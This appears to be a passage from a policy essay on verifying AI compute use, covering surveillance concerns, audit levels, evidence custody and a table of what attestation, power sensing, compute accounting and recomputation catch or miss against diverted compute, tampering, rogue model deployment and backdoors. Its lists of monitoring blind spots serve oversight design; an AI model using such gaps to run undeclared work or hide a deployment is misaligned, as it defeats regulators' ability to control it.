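The surveillance objection is harder to answer because a security team has to watch people to catch a disloyal employee. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) suggests requiring monitoring software on the work devices of high-risk organisations and researchers. Inspectors would oversee the software and could analyse its data automatically to protect privacy. But the software might also show a manager which employee had contacted a regulator. Whistleblowers are an important backup when technical methods fail, so monitoring that scared them off could make verification worse.

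Verification could also threaten users' privacy. Gloria Z considers mass surveillance in the name of AI governance one of the worst possible outcomes, but argues that a verifier doesn't have to read anyone's chats. A company could prove that every request goes through an attested program with the required safety filters, and log only how much computation each request took. The same method could show whether a government was misusing AI for surveillance.

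This protection depends on what the program does. A government could order the company to add a filter that reports political opinions, and the attestation would still pass once the new version was on the approved list. Users would have a fair chance of noticing only if the code were public.

But less monitoring may not reduce intrusion. *The Closing Window* (2026) predicts that states that don't trust chip monitoring may demand full visibility into each other's workloads. As a last resort, they might switch off their chips and let a rival's inspectors confirm it, but they would then lose the economic benefits of inference.

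### What each method catches

No single method covers all four kinds of subversion. The table assumes that the equipment works properly and that nobody has stolen its keys.

| Threat | Attestation | Power sensing | Compute accounting | Recomputation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Diverted compute | Catches unapproved software on attested servers; misses other servers | Catches activity on chips that should be idle; misses small jobs at busy sites | Catches chip-hours with no declared job; misses false labels and unlisted chips | Catches false records of declared jobs; misses unrecorded work |
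| Workload tampering | Catches altered programs; misses altered data unless the system also hashes it | Catches large changes in chip activity; misses an edited prompt | Catches jobs that take unexpectedly long; misses changes that add no chip time | Catches results that don't follow from the recorded inputs; misses bad inputs that someone approved |
| Rogue deployment | Catches unapproved software, and models if the system hashes them; misses an approved model exceeding its permissions | Catches a model on supposedly idle chips; misses one among similar jobs | Catches a model on unassigned chips; misses one on chips reserved for another job | Catches replies the declared model wouldn't give; misses unrecorded replies |
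| Backdoors | Catches firmware or software known to be bad; misses backdoors in approved code or weights | Misses nearly all | Misses nearly all | Catches training data swapped after approval; misses data poisoned before it |

Backdoors are the hardest of the four to catch. Ruiloba Portilla notes that existing methods of proving which data a model was trained on can fail if someone adds a small amount of harmful data. Repeating a computation on a second chip could expose a hardware backdoor that changes the first chip's results, unless the second chip has the same backdoor.

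*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) points out that power sensing across a whole datacentre would be ineffective if the site also ran power-hungry work unrelated to AI. It therefore proposes keeping AI chips in separate datacentres.

### Approved work can still be unsafe

All of these methods compare work with something somebody has declared or approved, such as a program's hash, a list of jobs or a recording of normal power use. They can show that the work matched, but not that it should have been approved. Cankaya and colleagues describe their traffic recorder's output as raw evidence. Someone still has to use it to check whether the declarations are correct and whether the declared work complies with the rules.

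Nuclear inspectors who verify a warhead by comparing it with a template must first establish that the template is authentic. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* compares this to the problem of authenticating its own reference recordings. But even a genuine recording of approved work doesn't show that the work is safe.

Recomputation has the same limit. It can expose an intruder who makes a server leak a model's weights, but if the model reveals its weights as part of its normal behaviour, the re-run will produce the same replies. Rinberg and colleagues state that their scheme doesn't defend against this.

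Someone has to test models and review code to decide what to approve. Examining a model's inner workings can't yet replace this. The UN Scientific Advisory Board considers current techniques inadequate for reliably verifying those workings to outsiders.

However, evidence about compute can make safety tests more useful. Petrie and colleagues suggest using receipts to show that a deployed model is one that passed an evaluation. Otherwise, a company could test one version and release another. Even an honest company might change a filter or give the model a new tool after an audit, which Brundage and colleagues call "configuration drift". Attestation could reveal such a change if the measurements covered those settings.

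They also describe how safe components can combine into an unsafe system, a problem that matching can't solve. A model may refuse harmful requests in a chat but still contribute to harm when other software connects it to tools and lets it work for hours. Even if every component matches its approved description, the approved combination could still be dangerous.

### Who should hold the evidence

A developer that keeps all the evidence to itself can respond quickly and doesn't have to share its secrets. But this arrangement is of little use to a regulator, because the developer can delete records or never create them. It also offers little protection against a senior insider who controls the security team.

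Small additions could reduce both problems. The developer could regularly give hashes of its records to an outsider. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* also suggests that high-risk organisations submit regular statements that no restricted research is active or planned, signed by perhaps five or more employees from different divisions. Its model is an American law that makes chief executives personally certify their companies' accounts. The signatures wouldn't prove anything about the chips, but a secret project would need more people to lie.

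An outside auditor could examine the records without publishing them. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of audit:

| Level | Duration | What the auditor could still miss | Rough cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Weeks to a few months | Undisclosed training runs and any deliberate concealment | $300,000–$600,000 |
| 2 | Months | Undisclosed training runs and sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
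| 3 | Several years | Compromised monitoring equipment, tampered hardware, or collusion among several parties | Several million dollars a year |
| 4 | Continuous | Completely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

Compute accounting matters most at levels 3 and 4, where the auditor no longer relies on the company's account of what it ran. Level 4 would add hardware attestation, destructive tests on samples of hardware, and several independent audit teams. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues considered level 3 very difficult and level 4 infeasible, but thought both might become possible during 2027 if significant investment began soon.

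Independence may be a bigger obstacle to audits than cost. Ten thousand chips at $2 per chip-hour cost about $175 million a year, so a $5 million audit would add less than 3%. But an auditor that depends on a company's fees has a reason to please it. At level 3, Brundage and colleagues would therefore require someone other than the audited company to pay. They also want auditors to draw adverse conclusions when a company refuses access without a good reason.

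Continuous access would let a regulator act while forbidden work is still going on. *How to Catch a GPU* distinguishes this kind of monitoring from audits, which catch false declarations afterwards. The difference matters more for larger clusters. The 10,000 chips in the earlier example would need almost ten months to reach California's threshold of 10²⁶ operations, so a monthly audit would leave plenty of time to intervene. A cluster of 300,000 such chips would need less than ten days.

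But continuous access makes the surveillance and security problems worse. The regulator would hold sensitive data from several competing companies, which would make it a valuable target for spies. It would also receive a stream of alarms, most of them false, that only the companies' own engineers could easily explain. Officials might misuse what they saw. If the system were used between rival states, the regulator's staff might include people working for the other side.

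For domestic regulation, it is probably best to divide the evidence among the developer, an outside auditor and the regulator. The developer would keep the detailed records and handle alarms. The auditor would receive hashes as the work ran, keep its own list of the chips, and choose records to check. The regulator would receive verified totals, with the power to demand more if they were inconsistent. For the largest clusters, it might need those totals every day. Rival states would need more, including their own recording equipment and some control over the building.

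Suppose somebody diverts 500 of a developer's 10,000 chips for a month under the divided arrangement. The developer's security team has a reason to look for an intruder's job and might find it within minutes. If the developer itself diverted the chips, its security team may say nothing, but the auditor should find either 360,000 unassigned chip-hours or false records for 5% of the chip-hours. If each record covers the same amount of chip time, 59 random checks would have a 95% chance of including a false one. Neither the totals nor the checks would reveal another 500 chips in a building unknown to the auditor.
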